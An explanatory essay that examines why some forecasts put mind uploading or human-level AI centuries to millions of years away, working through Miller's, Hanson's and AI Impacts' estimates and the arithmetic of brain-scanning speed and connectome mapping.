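# Predictions that AI or mind uploading is centuries to a million years away: what they assume about technological progress

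## Who says AI or mind uploading is thousands or millions of years away?

Mind uploading is the proposed copying of a particular person's mind into a computer to preserve their memory and character. Nobody can do it today, and forecasts of when it will be possible differ enormously. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted it for 2045. Kenneth D. Miller, a theoretical neuroscientist at Columbia University, was far less hopeful in his October 2015 *New York Times* article, "Will You Ever Be Able to Upload Your Brain?". He thought uploading was possible in principle, but wrote that a civilisation "perhaps thousands or even millions of years from now" might be able to do it. There is a milder dispute about when human-level AI will arrive, meaning AI that can do roughly every intellectual task a person can. Some writers who think it is possible say it could take centuries.

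### Miller's article and the reply to it

Miller gave two figures, for two different things. The smaller one concerns the connectome, a complete map of the connections between a brain's neurons. In a passage that the biologist PZ Myers reprinted in Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015), Miller wrote that the record at the time was a scrap of tissue with 1,700 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. A human brain, he wrote, has more than a hundred billion times as many. He thought nobody had a realistic estimate of how long mapping a whole brain would take, but his own "wild guess" was "centuries."

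The larger figure comes from Miller's sentence about preserving the dead, which BioEdge's *Mind the gap* quotes. Some people who hope for uploading expect to die before it exists, and want their brains stored until it does. Miller answered that it would almost certainly be a very long time before anyone could store a brain in enough detail, and for long enough, for a much later civilisation to recreate the mind. He guessed that this civilisation might be thousands or millions of years away. This is barely a forecast, since he hedged it with "perhaps" and "might" and gave no calculation.

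Sixteen days later, the Brain Preservation Foundation, which offers a prize for methods of preserving whole brains after death, published *Why Brain Emulation is Coming Sooner Than Many Think* (2015). The foundation agreed with Miller that whole brain emulation was possible, meaning a computer model of a particular brain detailed enough to behave as that brain would. It disagreed with him about the effort required. Its president, the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, had compared emulating a human brain to a "moon shot project", to which a society would have to devote large resources over decades. The foundation was optimistic mainly because emulation depends on computing and other information technologies, whose capability has tended to grow exponentially. It also pointed to new public money for brain research in Europe and the United States, and it hoped for validated ways of preserving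 a human brain within ten years.

The foundation then contrasted its estimate of decades with the view, which it attributed to Miller, that "such a project" could take thousands or even millions of years. But Miller had guessed how far away a capable civilisation might be, whereas the foundation was estimating how long the work would take once a society had decided to fund it. Both could be right. If a society began a forty-year project in 2400, it would finish in 2440, which fits both the foundation's estimate of decades of work and Miller's guess that the capability is "centuries" away.

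Hayworth himself seems to have held something like this combination. In his 2010 essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy*, he imagined an uploading procedure in about 2110. But he told Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, that a future of uploaded people was "probably centuries away", in an interview for *Can Our Minds Live Forever?*, published in Scientific American in February 2016. Hayworth was president of the organisation that had rebuked Miller for pessimism a few months earlier, and his estimate was of the same order as Miller's guess for the connectome alone.

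The two sides disagreed more about preservation, because the foundation needs a brain to last however long the wait is. Shermer watched researchers infuse a rabbit's brain with a fixative that binds its proteins into a gel, then cool it to −130 °C. He wrote that it could keep for millennia at that temperature. The method won the foundation's small-mammal prize in January 2016. This partly answers Miller's doubt about time, but less so his doubt about detail, because the judges were looking for intact wiring and Miller thought that a mind depends on much more than that.

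### Other long figures

Few people predict millions of years, as Miller does. Dobromir Rahnev, who studies perception at Georgia Tech, wrote in the university's *Can You Upload a Human Mind Into a Computer?* (2025) that he would be "shocked" if uploading worked in the next 100 years, but that it might in 200. The economist Robin Hanson estimated that human-level AI would take two to four centuries, based on asking researchers how far their own fields had come toward it. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers argued that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will arrive "within centuries" unless something prevents it.

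These figures answer different questions. Rahnev thinks uploading will take at least a hundred years. Chalmers's phrase sets only an upper limit, so AI that arrived next year would satisfy it. He used it to define "before long" in his argument, and he chose centuries because enthusiasts were talking of decades and he wanted a claim that looked conservative by comparison. His own estimate was much shorter. He would have been surprised by human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

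Readers easily lose this distinction. When the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) summarised the argument, he reported that Chalmers estimated AI to be centuries away, and concluded that the far more intelligent systems to follow would not arrive in the lifetime of anyone now living. Prinz mistook a cautious outer limit for a prediction of delay, much as Miller's aside about a distant civilisation was mistaken for an estimate of how long an engineering project would take.

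It is hard to establish how unusual Miller's figure is among neuroscientists. The blogger SelfAwarePatterns, in *The feasibility of mind uploading*, called thousands or millions of years "extremely pessimistic" and wrote that most neuroscientists he had read thought a century or two might be enough. This is one reader's impression rather than a survey, but it fits the estimate Rahnev gave ten years later.

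### What the terms cover

The disputed technologies overlap, but a predicted date for one does not apply to the others. A connectome is a map of which neurons connect to which, and researchers could complete one without being able to run it as a simulation. Miller called it only a first step. An emulation has to run, and Chalmers, following earlier work by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, requires it to simulate the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. Uploading requires still more, because the copy must match a particular person. A model that behaved like a generic healthy human brain would be a major achievement in neuroscience but would not meet that requirement.

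A working emulation of a human brain would count as human-level AI under Chalmers's definition, which is based only on behaviour and leaves open whether the system is conscious. Human-level AI therefore cannot arrive later than the first successful emulation. It could arrive much earlier, because engineers might build it without copying any brain. Someone can therefore consistently expect human-level AI this century and uploading in a thousand years.

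People can also make three separate claims about any of these technologies: that it is possible in principle, that it will happen, and that it will happen by a certain date. Each claim needs support that the previous one doesn't provide. Rahnev makes all three in a short article, writing that uploading should be possible in theory, that he fully expects it to become a reality one day, and that 200 years might be enough.

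Uploading is possible in principle if the brain is a physical system and no natural law forbids a sufficiently exact model of it, however hard that model may be to build. Miller, Hayworth and Rahnev all grant this. Myers barely does, if at all. He argued that an upload must reproduce the arrangement of individual molecules in one particular brain, and that physical limits on handling molecules so precisely put this out of reach, so the question of a date hardly arises for him.

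Predicting that a possible technology will be built involves predicting what people will do, since somebody has to want it, fund it and be able to work on it long enough to finish. Chalmers calls anything that would stop people from developing a technology they are capable of developing a "defeater", and he lists disasters, disinclination and active prevention. He adds that considerations internal to AI cannot rule these out. A neuroscientist's expertise does not rule them out either. Rahnev supports his expectation with the Moon landings, the sequencing of the human genome and the eradication of smallpox. These are all hard things that people achieved, and it would be harder to compile a list of possible things that nobody ever did.

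Predicting a date requires estimating how fast technology will progress and how much progress is needed. Most of the long predictions give little support for either estimate. Rahnev notes that technology is advancing exponentially and that billionaires will be glad to pay for mind uploading, yet he doubts that a century will be enough. He must think a great deal of progress is still needed, and he admits that nobody knows how much detail a simulated brain needs to work.

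### Two kinds of scepticism about the dates

In *Will You Ever Be Able To Upload Your Brain?*, readers of the technology site Slashdot argued over Miller's article in the month it appeared. One found it "almost silly" to suppose that any advance would take centuries, given how fast science grows. Another told an optimist that he was expressing a "deeply held faith in continued technological progress" and asked how he would defend it. These anonymous remarks have no weight as evidence, but better-known writers have made the same two objections to very distant dates.

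One objection is that the dates are too late. In a reply to Miller that Freethought Blogs also reprinted, the psychologist Gary Marcus accepted Miller's account of the brain's complexity but complained that he had extrapolated without any regard to the pace of technological progress. Marcus thought the ratio between complexity and the pace of progress was what mattered. He recalled that two hundred years earlier people had thought flying machines more or less impossible, and he gave brain uploads a very good chance of arriving "within a century or two at most".

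The University of Western Australia's *Could you move from your biological body to a computer?* applies the same reasoning with numbers. Scientists might map a mouse's brain within ten years, and a human brain is about 1,000 times as complex, so the human map would take 10,000 years at an unchanging speed. The article rejects that figure because speed does change. The first human genome took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to sequence, while the fastest laboratories now sequence one in hours for about $100. If mapping speed doubled every ten years, a job that would take 10,000 years at today's speed would take about 94.

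Marcus's examples are weak evidence because he chose them from among the successes. Myers offered jet-packs as a counterexample. He also observed that sequencing a genome has not shown in detail how it gives rise to a cell, so rapid progress in counting parts may bring no progress on the harder problem.

The other objection is that long dates assume progress that nobody can promise. Sebastian Seung, a computational neuroscientist then at MIT, made this objection in his book *Connectome* (2012) when he criticised cryonics, the practice of storing the dead at very low temperatures in the hope that later medicine will revive them. Scientific American's *Will You Live Forever or until Your Next Software Release* quotes an advance copy, in which he wrote that cryonics members expect a future civilisation to resurrect them "based only on their faith in limitless technological progress". He may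 have dropped the phrase before publication. In *new book from leading neuroscientist in support of cryonics*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a reader who bought the finished book quotes a blunter wording, that cryonics rests on "faith rather than evidence".

Seung's remark also applies to Miller, although Seung made it three years before Miller's article. To upload minds in a million years' time, a civilisation must survive that long and must have kept or regained the ability to do advanced science. Seung made the need for survival explicit when he wrote that, if a faithful simulation had to include every atom of the brain, the computing power would be out of the question "unless your remote descendants survive for galactic time scales". Hayworth, by contrast, told Shermer, "I refuse to accept that the human race will stop technological and scientific progress", which expresses resolve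 but gives no reason to expect progress to continue.

People in storage need more than continued progress to be revived. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out in *time traveling refugees* that they also trust a company to keep them safe for as long as it takes, and a later society to want them back. Eleven bodies decomposed in the care of one early company. Brooks thinks scientists would have revived Ötzi, the man who lay in an Alpine glacier for some 5,000 years, if they had known how, but he doubts they would have revived ten thousand like him.

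Defenders of cryonics reject the comparison with religion. Biostasis' *Connectome* (2012), a review of Seung's book, objects that if acting on a strong belief without conclusive evidence is religious, then so is choosing an experimental treatment in an ordinary hospital. This is a fair reply to the word "faith". But the reviewer also writes that the gap in time between stabilising and treating the patient sets cryonics apart from mainstream medicine, and this gap worries the second kind of sceptic. The organisation storing the patient has to survive until treatment is possible, not just for the year or so that a drug trial might take.

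The two objections point in opposite directions, but they are compatible, and both concern the rate of progress. The map would need 10,000 years at today's speed, or 94 years if speed doubled every ten years. If the doubling stops after fifty years and speed then stays level, the map takes about 350 years. If the work itself stops after fifty years and nobody resumes it, the map is never finished. Somebody might therefore believe that uploading will probably arrive within two centuries if it arrives at all, and reject a date of a million years both because it is too late and because it assumes that uploading will arrive. When *Scientific American* asked Seung whether he thought such technologies would ever materialise, he declined to answer, saying that it is "impossible to predict events so far in the future" and that his opinion was no more likely to be correct than anyone else's.

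## How does an estimate of centuries for AI come about?

Miller guessed at his dates, but Robin Hanson calculated his estimate of two to four centuries for human-level AI. Hanson had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference of AI researchers who specialized in probability, and he assessed what the field had done since then. Hanson (2012) writes in *AI Progress Estimate* that the most impressive demonstration there was a program that described short videos in words. Human judges thought that 26.7% of its descriptions were true and that 7.9% picked out an important event.

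Hanson guessed that in twenty years AI had come 5 to 10% of the way to human abilities, at least in the areas he knew best, with no noticeable acceleration. A few colleagues at the conference who had been in the field that long roughly agreed. He kept asking researchers the same question at workshops and private events until 2017, and collected about 15 answers. The fractional-progress method takes such a percentage and extends the same pace until it reaches 100%.

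### From a percentage to a date

If a field has covered a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years and continues at that pace, the whole distance takes 20/*f* years. An answer of 5% gives 20/0.05, or 400 years, and an answer of 10% gives 200. Twenty of those years have already passed, so 380 or 180 remain. Hanson's "two to four centuries" is this range, rounded.

The individual answers varied much more than that range suggests. The *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, a page by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists them by subfield. Claire Cardie said that natural language processing had come 20% of the way, which leaves 80 years. Wendy Hall put computer-assisted training at 1% or less, which leaves at least 1,980. Thore Husfeldt put explanations that humans can understand at less than 0.5%, which leaves nearly 4,000. Boi Faltings said that programs for constraint satisfaction (finding values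 that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable) had passed human ability twenty years earlier. The same division therefore gives anything from no wait to about 4,000 years, and a single date for AI depends on how one combines the fields.

In his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimated that it would take two to four centuries for half of the subfields to reach human level. He expected a broadly capable AI to take longer, because it would probably need human-level abilities in most of them. It could also take less time. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* points out that people might count a system as generally intelligent once it had mastered a few subfields. It also notes that some important subfields may not exist yet.

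The division only works if "5% of the way" means something definite, and nobody has a unit for it. A respondent has to picture the field as it was, as it is and as it would be at human level, then judge where the present falls between the other two. Small disagreements in that judgment produce large differences in the estimate, because the percentage is the divisor. Henry Kautz put language at 10% in 2016 where Cardie had said 20% in 2013, and that difference alone changes the wait from 80 years to 180. Hanson tried to remove one source of bias by asking people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, since anyone looking back can define a field by the parts that went well.

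The other assumption is that the pace stays constant. Of the nine people in Hanson's sample who gave a view on whether the pace was changing, three said progress was steady, two said it was slowing and four said it was speeding up. Those four all answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them said the acceleration had begun only a few years earlier. Nobody reported acceleration in 2012. The method turns each answer into an average over twenty years, so a recent change of pace hardly affects the result.

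### Why a second survey gave 36 years

In 2016 AI Impacts similarly asked machine learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the remaining distance to human level it had covered in that time. AI Impacts then extrapolated both surveys from 2020, assuming that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Who answered | Number of people | Median wait from 2020 | Implied date |
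|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal sample | about 15 | 372 years | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the field | 8 | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years in the field | 38 | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years | 2044 |

The figure of 372 years comes from a single answer of 5%, given in 2012, so it is less precise than it looks. That answer implies 400 years in total, and subtracting the 20 already gone and the 8 between 2012 and 2020 leaves 372. The 107 are those left from 111 after AI Impacts excluded people who thought their subfield had already arrived.

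Hanson suggested the filter by experience after AI Impacts showed him a result a tenth of his own, because he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field. Applying the same limit closed part of the gap, but the filtered sample had only eight people, and their figure of 142 years is still well under half of Hanson's 372. The samples also covered different subfields. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey reported as a subfield.

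AI Impacts offers two reasons why people with more experience in a field might give longer estimates. Newcomers may overestimate the significance of recent progress, in which case the veterans' estimates are more reliable. Or most of the progress may be recent, and veterans average it with the slower years before. Suppose a field covers 2% of the distance to its goal in fifteen years and another 8% in the next five. Someone who was there throughout would correctly report 10% in twenty years, which leaves 180 years at that rate. Someone who joined five years ago would correctly report 8 of the 98 percentage points that remained, which leaves about 56 years. In the 2016 survey, 67% of respondents said that progress was accelerating, which supports the second explanation but can't show that the acceleration will last.

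One result is a reason not to read much into any of these percentages. People who named all of machine learning as their subfield gave answers that imply a median of 32 years, while those who named a narrow part of it gave answers that imply 44. If the whole field reaches human level only when every part does, it cannot do so 12 years before its parts.

When the same researchers gave a date directly, their median was also 2056. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noticed early on that Hanson's sample disagrees with such direct forecasts. She suggested that his small sample might have come from slow subfields or from researchers who were hard to impress. Hanson thinks the direct forecasts are at fault. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, he said that people are overconfident about anything abstract and far away, and that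 researchers gave times about twice as long when asked when most people would lose their jobs. He would rather ask them about something they have watched for twenty years. That is sensible, but they have watched only the past pace of progress, and the date still depends on the assumption that this pace will continue.

### How much computing a constant pace would need

Mark Xu, writing up interviews with the researcher Carl Shulman, asked what had driven the pace of progress. Over the twenty years before Hanson's survey, the compute available to AI researchers grew about a thousandfold. (Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP.) If that increase covered 5% of the distance, then continuing at the same pace for 372 years would mean another 18.6 thousandfold increases, which multiply to about 10<sup>56</sup>.

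Xu's more careful version projects spending and the price of computation separately. At 3.5% growth a year, the world economy would be about 10<sup>5</sup> times larger after 372 years, and he assumes that spending on the largest training run grows at the same rate. The price of computation had been falling tenfold every 7.7 years, so if that continued, the same money would buy 10<sup>48</sup> times as much computation by the end of the period. Multiplying the two factors makes the largest training run 10<sup>53</sup> times larger. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which Xu took as the state of the art, needed about 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train, so the largest training run would use 10<sup>76</sup> FLOP by the 2390s. He left out the rising share of the economy that goes to AI, which would have made the number larger.

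Xu and Shulman call this absurd because evolution has already produced human intelligence, without a designer, using vastly less computation than 10<sup>76</sup> FLOP, even counting the activity of every nervous system along the way. Engineers would not need more computation than evolution used, even if they could only imitate its search. This comparison would be misleading if evolution had been extraordinarily lucky on Earth, and our own existence can't rule that out, because only a planet where intelligence evolved would have anyone to make the comparison. Xu and Shulman considered this possibility and thought that evolving intelligence was little harder than Earth's history suggests, partly because evolution has arrived at similar solutions more than once.

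They concluded that the experts' percentages must rise faster as the field gets closer to its goal, and illustrated this with compound interest. A dollar that grows at 10% a year becomes ten billion dollars after about 241 years. It reaches one billion, a tenth of the target, after 217. An investor who took this as 10% of the way and multiplied the time by ten would expect a total wait of 2,174 years, although only 24 remained. The investor would get a better estimate by counting how many times the money had multiplied by ten. On that scale, ten dollars is a tenth of the way, and multiplying the 24 years it takes to get there by ten gives the right answer.

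Xu's evidence that AI researchers think like the first investor is indirect. He notes that when chimpanzees appeared, evolution was more than 99% of the way to humans in time and more than 90% of the way in brain size, yet few people would describe an AI with a chimpanzee's mind as 90% of the way to a human one. If people judge AI progress this way, their estimates of it will stay low until shortly before AI reaches human level.

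It is reasonable to argue that compute was never the bottleneck, but Hanson is badly placed to do so. The argument is that even with unlimited compute, researchers in 2012 would not have known how to build a human-level AI, so perhaps the thousandfold growth was incidental and the 372 years are the time needed to work out the ideas. Hanson, however, has argued that better hardware is the main source of better algorithms, because it lets researchers try more ideas. He has also measured AI progress in doublings of the economy, about twenty of them in three centuries, so that a faster economy would bring AI sooner. The topic list for his episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution includes the claim that computing power grows exponentially while automation grows steadily. He seems to accept that each step toward human level takes another multiplication of compute, and to accept the implications.

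This objection counts against a late date only if the compute evolution used is an upper limit on what AI needs. Compute cannot grow by a factor of 10<sup>53</sup>, and Xu himself says that his extrapolation goes past what physics allows, so if AI did need that much, 372 years would be too short. The objection is also weaker against shorter estimates. For the 142 years of the most experienced respondents, the same calculation gives 10<sup>43</sup> FLOP, which Xu calls "more arguable but still extremely high", since it is about the scale of evolution.

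### How the surveyed fields have done since

Some of the answers can now be compared with events. At the pace Cardie reported, one percentage point a year, language programs would have gone from 20% of the way in 2013 to about 33% in 2026. At Kautz's pace, they would be about 15% of the way.

Hardly anyone would now put them so low. Second Thoughts' *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable* describes the AI systems of 2025 as able to hold "erudite conversation on literally any subject" and as surpassing elite humans in mathematics and coding competitions. That is an enthusiast's wording, and the systems still have faults that a competent person doesn't. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that they do not automatically learn from new experience, lose track of important information in long conversations, and sometimes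 make basic logical mistakes. Even so, people use these systems every day for writing and conversation, whereas the program that impressed Hanson in 2012 wrote false descriptions about three times out of four.

Analogical reasoning is harder to score. Melanie Mitchell, who gave Hanson an estimate of 5% for it, has worked on puzzles about strings of letters, such as what *z* becomes if *a* becomes *ab*. Around 2023, somebody informally tried ten such puzzles on an OpenAI language model and reported one mistake, but the model's training text may well have included the puzzles. These puzzles also don't test the most demanding kind of analogy, where a scientist sees one part of nature in terms of another. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that a human-level system should be able to produce a new theory of physics as Einstein did, and that current systems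 were "nowhere near" that.

Progress has been least convincing in robotics. Aaron Dollar told Hanson in 2014 that robotic grasping had come less than 1% of the way in twenty years, though he saw it speeding up. Without any speedup, the rest would take at least 1,980 years. In the same January interview, which Marcus (2026) quotes at length in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis said that AI was "still way off" human physical ability, but he was thinking of elite athletes, a much higher standard than picking up a cup. People who follow the subject closely disagree about what robots will be able to do soon. Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* discusses when AI systems could sustain themselves with no people left alive, which would probably require capable robots. Ajeya Cotra thinks this is nearly imminent, while Timothy B. Lee thinks it may never happen.

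How much this matters depends on the definition of human-level AI. If it means the ability to do roughly every intellectual task, poor robot dexterity does not delay it, and the assumption of a constant pace has failed in the field that matters most. If it also includes physical skill, as it does for Hassabis, the slow fields could still determine when it arrives. Even so, hardly anyone in this argument now predicts that it will take centuries. Hassabis told an interviewer in the autumn of 2026 that he expected human-level AI within two to three years. Marcus, the psychologist who had criticised Miller for ignoring the pace of progress, thinks Hassabis is too optimistic and predicts that it won't arrive this decade.

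Hanson's second yardstick is what the world spends its money on, which does not depend on anyone's sense of distance. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were the latest sensations, he observed that the world spends far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. AI's share had long been very low and was rising very slowly, and he thought the time to worry would be when it was high. A guest on the 2025 podcast episode *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, which featured Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, said that anyone who extends this trend, as Hanson likes to do, will conclude that full automation is centuries off.

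Measuring AI by its use has some merit. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) argues that even an expensive test built from realistic work tasks is a poor guide to when AI will be able to do the jobs themselves. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* reports a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, but also that AI still struggles to run a business. However, a small share of use, like a small percentage of progress, doesn't show how long the rest will take. Suppose AI's share of the world's pay went from 0.05% to 0.1% in a year. It would take almost two thousand years to reach 100% if it gained the same amount every year, but only ten if it doubled every year. One year's figures aren't enough to determine which is more likely, so the forecast depends mostly on which growth pattern the forecaster assumes.

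### What Hanson says now

Hanson's dates have changed less than the field has. In his 2012 post, he thought AI probably needed another hundred years or more, and possibly many centuries, if the pace did not change. In the 2019 interview, he still thought it would take at least a century and perhaps several. In the piece on what the world pays for, he gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI. He was "pretty sure" it would not come in the next thirty years, and offered to bet on it. His median is more than two centuries earlier than the 2392 that AI Impacts calculated from his survey, so he evidently did not take his date directly from the division.

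Hanson also doubts that AI will arrive surprisingly early, for a reason largely separate from the survey. If the average wait were two centuries and AI could arrive in one jump at any moment, the chance would be about half a percent every year. Hanson told AI Impacts that this would be high enough to act on, but that innovation rarely works this way. Most of it comes in many small steps. For example, the performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up a small part of the total gain. If AI also comes in small steps, and is at most halfway there, it is very unlikely to cover the rest in five years. Hanson had a personal reason for caution as well. In 1983, dramatic AI demonstrations persuaded him to leave graduate school for Silicon Valley, and he has said that similar ones have appeared in every decade since 1950.

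By 2024 he was talking about dates differently. The topics listed for the episode of The Cognitive Revolution include achieving full human-level AI in the next 60 to 90 years, reaching and exceeding it in the next 1,000, and an innovation pause of several centuries. The list doesn't show how likely he thought each of these was, but it suggests that he had begun to ask whether AI would arrive before progress stopped, which can't be answered by assuming a constant pace of progress.

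Hanson's 2026 post *This time is always different* argues against pausing AI development and describes AIs as humanity's descendants, who are inheriting its values from its texts. The post gives no date for human-level AI, though some readers took it as a sign that he now expects it soon. He comes closest to giving a date in a podcast interview from the same year, Info-Tech Research Group's *Robin Hanson*, where he looks back on *The Age of Em* and its world of emulated brains. He still sees a substantial chance that emulations will be the first human-level AI. But he says that in the last few years he has come to fear, "and maybe even expect", that this future "will be put off for longer than I had hoped".

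## How does an estimate of millennia for mind uploading come about?

Dividing the volume of a human brain by the volume a microscope can scan in a year gives a wait of thousands of years, like Miller's. *Would You Like to Be Uploaded to a Computer When You Die?*, a How We Get To Next article from about 2016, uses this method to get 24,000 years. It also quotes the neuroscientist Randal Koene, who was betting that people would be able to emulate an entire brain within 75 years. The two figures conflict less than they seem to, because the longer one is for a single microscope that never gets faster.

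### The steps of an upload

Most proposals for uploading have five steps. Technicians first preserve the brain with a fixative. They then scan it by cutting it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photographing each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces every neuron from one slice to the next and marks the synapses, and people correct its mistakes, to produce a map of the brain's connections called the connectome. Modellers write equations for how each neuron and synapse behaves, and fit the numbers in those equations to the particular brain. Finally, a computer runs the model, connected to a real or simulated body.

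Preserving the brain takes little time compared with the other steps, and running the model already looks manageable. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons needs about 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second and one or two terabytes of memory. A single modern chip can calculate that fast, though it holds only about a quarter of a terabyte. The report also describes a simulation with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, which ran on 14,012 graphics processors and was 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its makers estimated the wiring from medical scans divided into blocks 3 mm across, so the simulation tested the hardware but did not copy any person's brain.

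That leaves scanning, tracing and modelling. Tracing currently needs the most human labour, and modelling could take the longest because nobody knows how much a model must include. But people base numerical estimates on scanning because engineers can measure its speed.

### Scanning at one cubic millimetre a week

The article gives the average human brain a volume of 1,260 cubic centimetres, which is 1.26 million cubic millimetres. At one cubic millimetre a week, the scan takes 1.26 million weeks, or about 24,150 years. (The writer put the speed at "a few weeks" for each cubic millimetre, but only one week gives 24,000 years. Three weeks would give 72,000.)

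A thousand microscopes working at the same speed would finish in 24 years. If there is only one microscope but its speed keeps doubling, the sum is a little harder, because each year it covers more than it did the year before. Call the time needed at today's speed *W* and the doubling time *T*, both in years. After *t* years, the microscope has done as much as it would have done in (*T* / ln 2) × (2<sup>*t*/*T*</sup> − 1) years at today's speed. Setting that equal to *W* and solving for *t* gives:

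*t* = *T* × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + *W* × ln 2 / *T*)

With *W* at 24,150 and a doubling every ten years, the number inside the brackets is about 1,675. Its base-2 logarithm is 10.7, so the scan takes 10.7 doublings, or 107 years. With a doubling every two years, the logarithm is 13.0 and the scan takes 26 years.

As with the investor in Xu's example, the share completed is a poor guide to the time left. With a doubling every ten years, the microscope has scanned less than 2% of the brain after fifty years but needs only 57 more years to finish, and it scans half of the brain in the last ten.

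Electron microscopes have changed since the article appeared, and the fastest now split their beam into 91 smaller beams that scan side by side. In bursts they record up to 3.6 billion voxels (three-dimensional pixels) a second, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the sustained rate at 100 to 200 million once downtime and changes of sample are included. Specialists usually want voxels 10 to 20 nanometres across, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide. At 10 nanometres, a cubic millimetre contains 100,000<sup>3</sup>, or 10<sup>15</sup>, voxels. Scanning it at 200 million voxels a second takes five million seconds, or 58 days. One microscope would therefore need about 200,000 years to scan a human brain, or 400,000 years at 100 million voxels a second.

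The estimate based on a newer microscope is therefore eight times longer than the magazine's, and the difference in voxel size is enough to explain this. Voxels 20 nanometres across have eight times the volume of voxels 10 nanometres across, so with the larger voxels the same microscope would image a cubic millimetre in about a week and a human brain in 25,000 years. Both sizes are within the range that specialists accept. The table shows what each starting speed implies under different assumptions.

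| Assumption | One week per mm³ | 58 days per mm³ |
|---|---|---|
| One microscope, no improvement | 24,000 years | 200,000 years |
| One microscope, speed doubles every ten years | 107 years | 138 years |
| One microscope, speed doubles every two years | 26 years | 32 years |
| A thousand microscopes, no improvement | 24 years | 200 years |
| A thousand microscopes, speed doubles every ten years | 14 years | 39 years |

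Eight times as much work takes eight times as long if speed never changes. If speed keeps doubling, it needs only about three more doublings, or roughly thirty more years in the second row and six in the third. A forecaster can therefore start from the same measured speed and arrive at a date a few decades away or 200,000 years away, depending on the growth rate and budget they assume.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost $16,500 (in 2025 dollars) for the first connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, published in 1986, and about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The cost has therefore halved about every five and a half years. If scanning speed doubled as often, one microscope would finish a human brain in about 60 to 80 years, depending on voxel size. But much of the savings came from software that replaced human tracing, so microscopes may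 not improve at the same pace.

More money could shorten the wait without any new invention. Zanichelli and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 electron microscopes could scan a human brain in ten years at current speeds. An advanced instrument costs between $0.5 million and $10 million, so buying that many would cost $15 billion to $300 billion, and maintaining them for three to five years would cost about as much again. A rich country could afford the lower figure, but none has a reason to spend it yet because nobody could turn the images into a working model.

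### How much has been mapped

The adult fruit fly's brain is the largest with a finished connectome. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, mapping it took hundreds of scientists six years, with help from AI tools and volunteers around the world. The table shows the state of brain mapping in autumn 2025, using figures that Zanichelli and colleagues collected.

| Animal | Neurons | Brain volume | What researchers have mapped down to synapses |
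|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | about 0.04 mm³ | Whole brain of a female, whole central nervous system of a male |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | about 0.08 mm³ | Whole brain scanned and traced by software, with corrections under way |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 420–500 mm³ | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, with few neurons corrected |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 1.2 million mm³ | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, with 104 neurons corrected |

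The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a consortium set up in 2016 that published its results in 2025. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million automatically detected synapses. A human brain has about 325,000 times as many synapses as this sample, and more than a hundred billion times as many as the 1,700 that Miller cited in 2015. The record therefore grew about 300,000-fold in ten years, and another increase of roughly that size would match the number in a human brain.

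This is evidence against Miller's guess of "centuries", but it doesn't show that the job will be done in ten years. People had checked every connection in the small sample, but by January 2025 they had corrected only about 1,700 nerve fibres in the large one. Much of the growth also came from spending more on one sample, and nobody can increase a budget 300,000-fold a second time.

In the next projects, two American groups each aim to map up to 10 mm³ of mouse brain, or 2 to 3% of it. One of the projects, led from Harvard, had a budget of $33 million. At that price per cubic millimetre, a whole mouse brain would cost about $1.65 billion and a human brain about $4 trillion. Scanning costs lead to a similar figure for the mouse. Twenty of the 91-beam microscopes could scan a mouse brain in about four years, which would cost $0.7 billion to $3.5 billion at $1,000 to $5,000 per hour for each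 microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues expect a full mouse programme to cost from $100 million to billions of dollars.

These estimates are rough. Elsewhere, the same researchers calculate that scanning a mouse brain in five years would take 40 to 50 microscopes, which is two or three times as much machine time. Funding is also uncertain, since changes in priorities at the US National Institutes of Health seem to have disrupted the Harvard project's funding in early 2025, though the work appears to be continuing without it. The McGovern Institute reports that researchers expect the mouse map to take another 10 to 15 years.

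Tracing neurons through the images takes more work than scanning. A nerve fibre one millimetre long can cross 50,000 images, and if the software loses the fibre in just one, it may attach the rest to the wrong cell. For the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that rate, correcting all 86 billion neurons in a brain would take about 300 billion hours, or 150 million years of full-time work for one person. A hundred thousand people would need 1,500 years.

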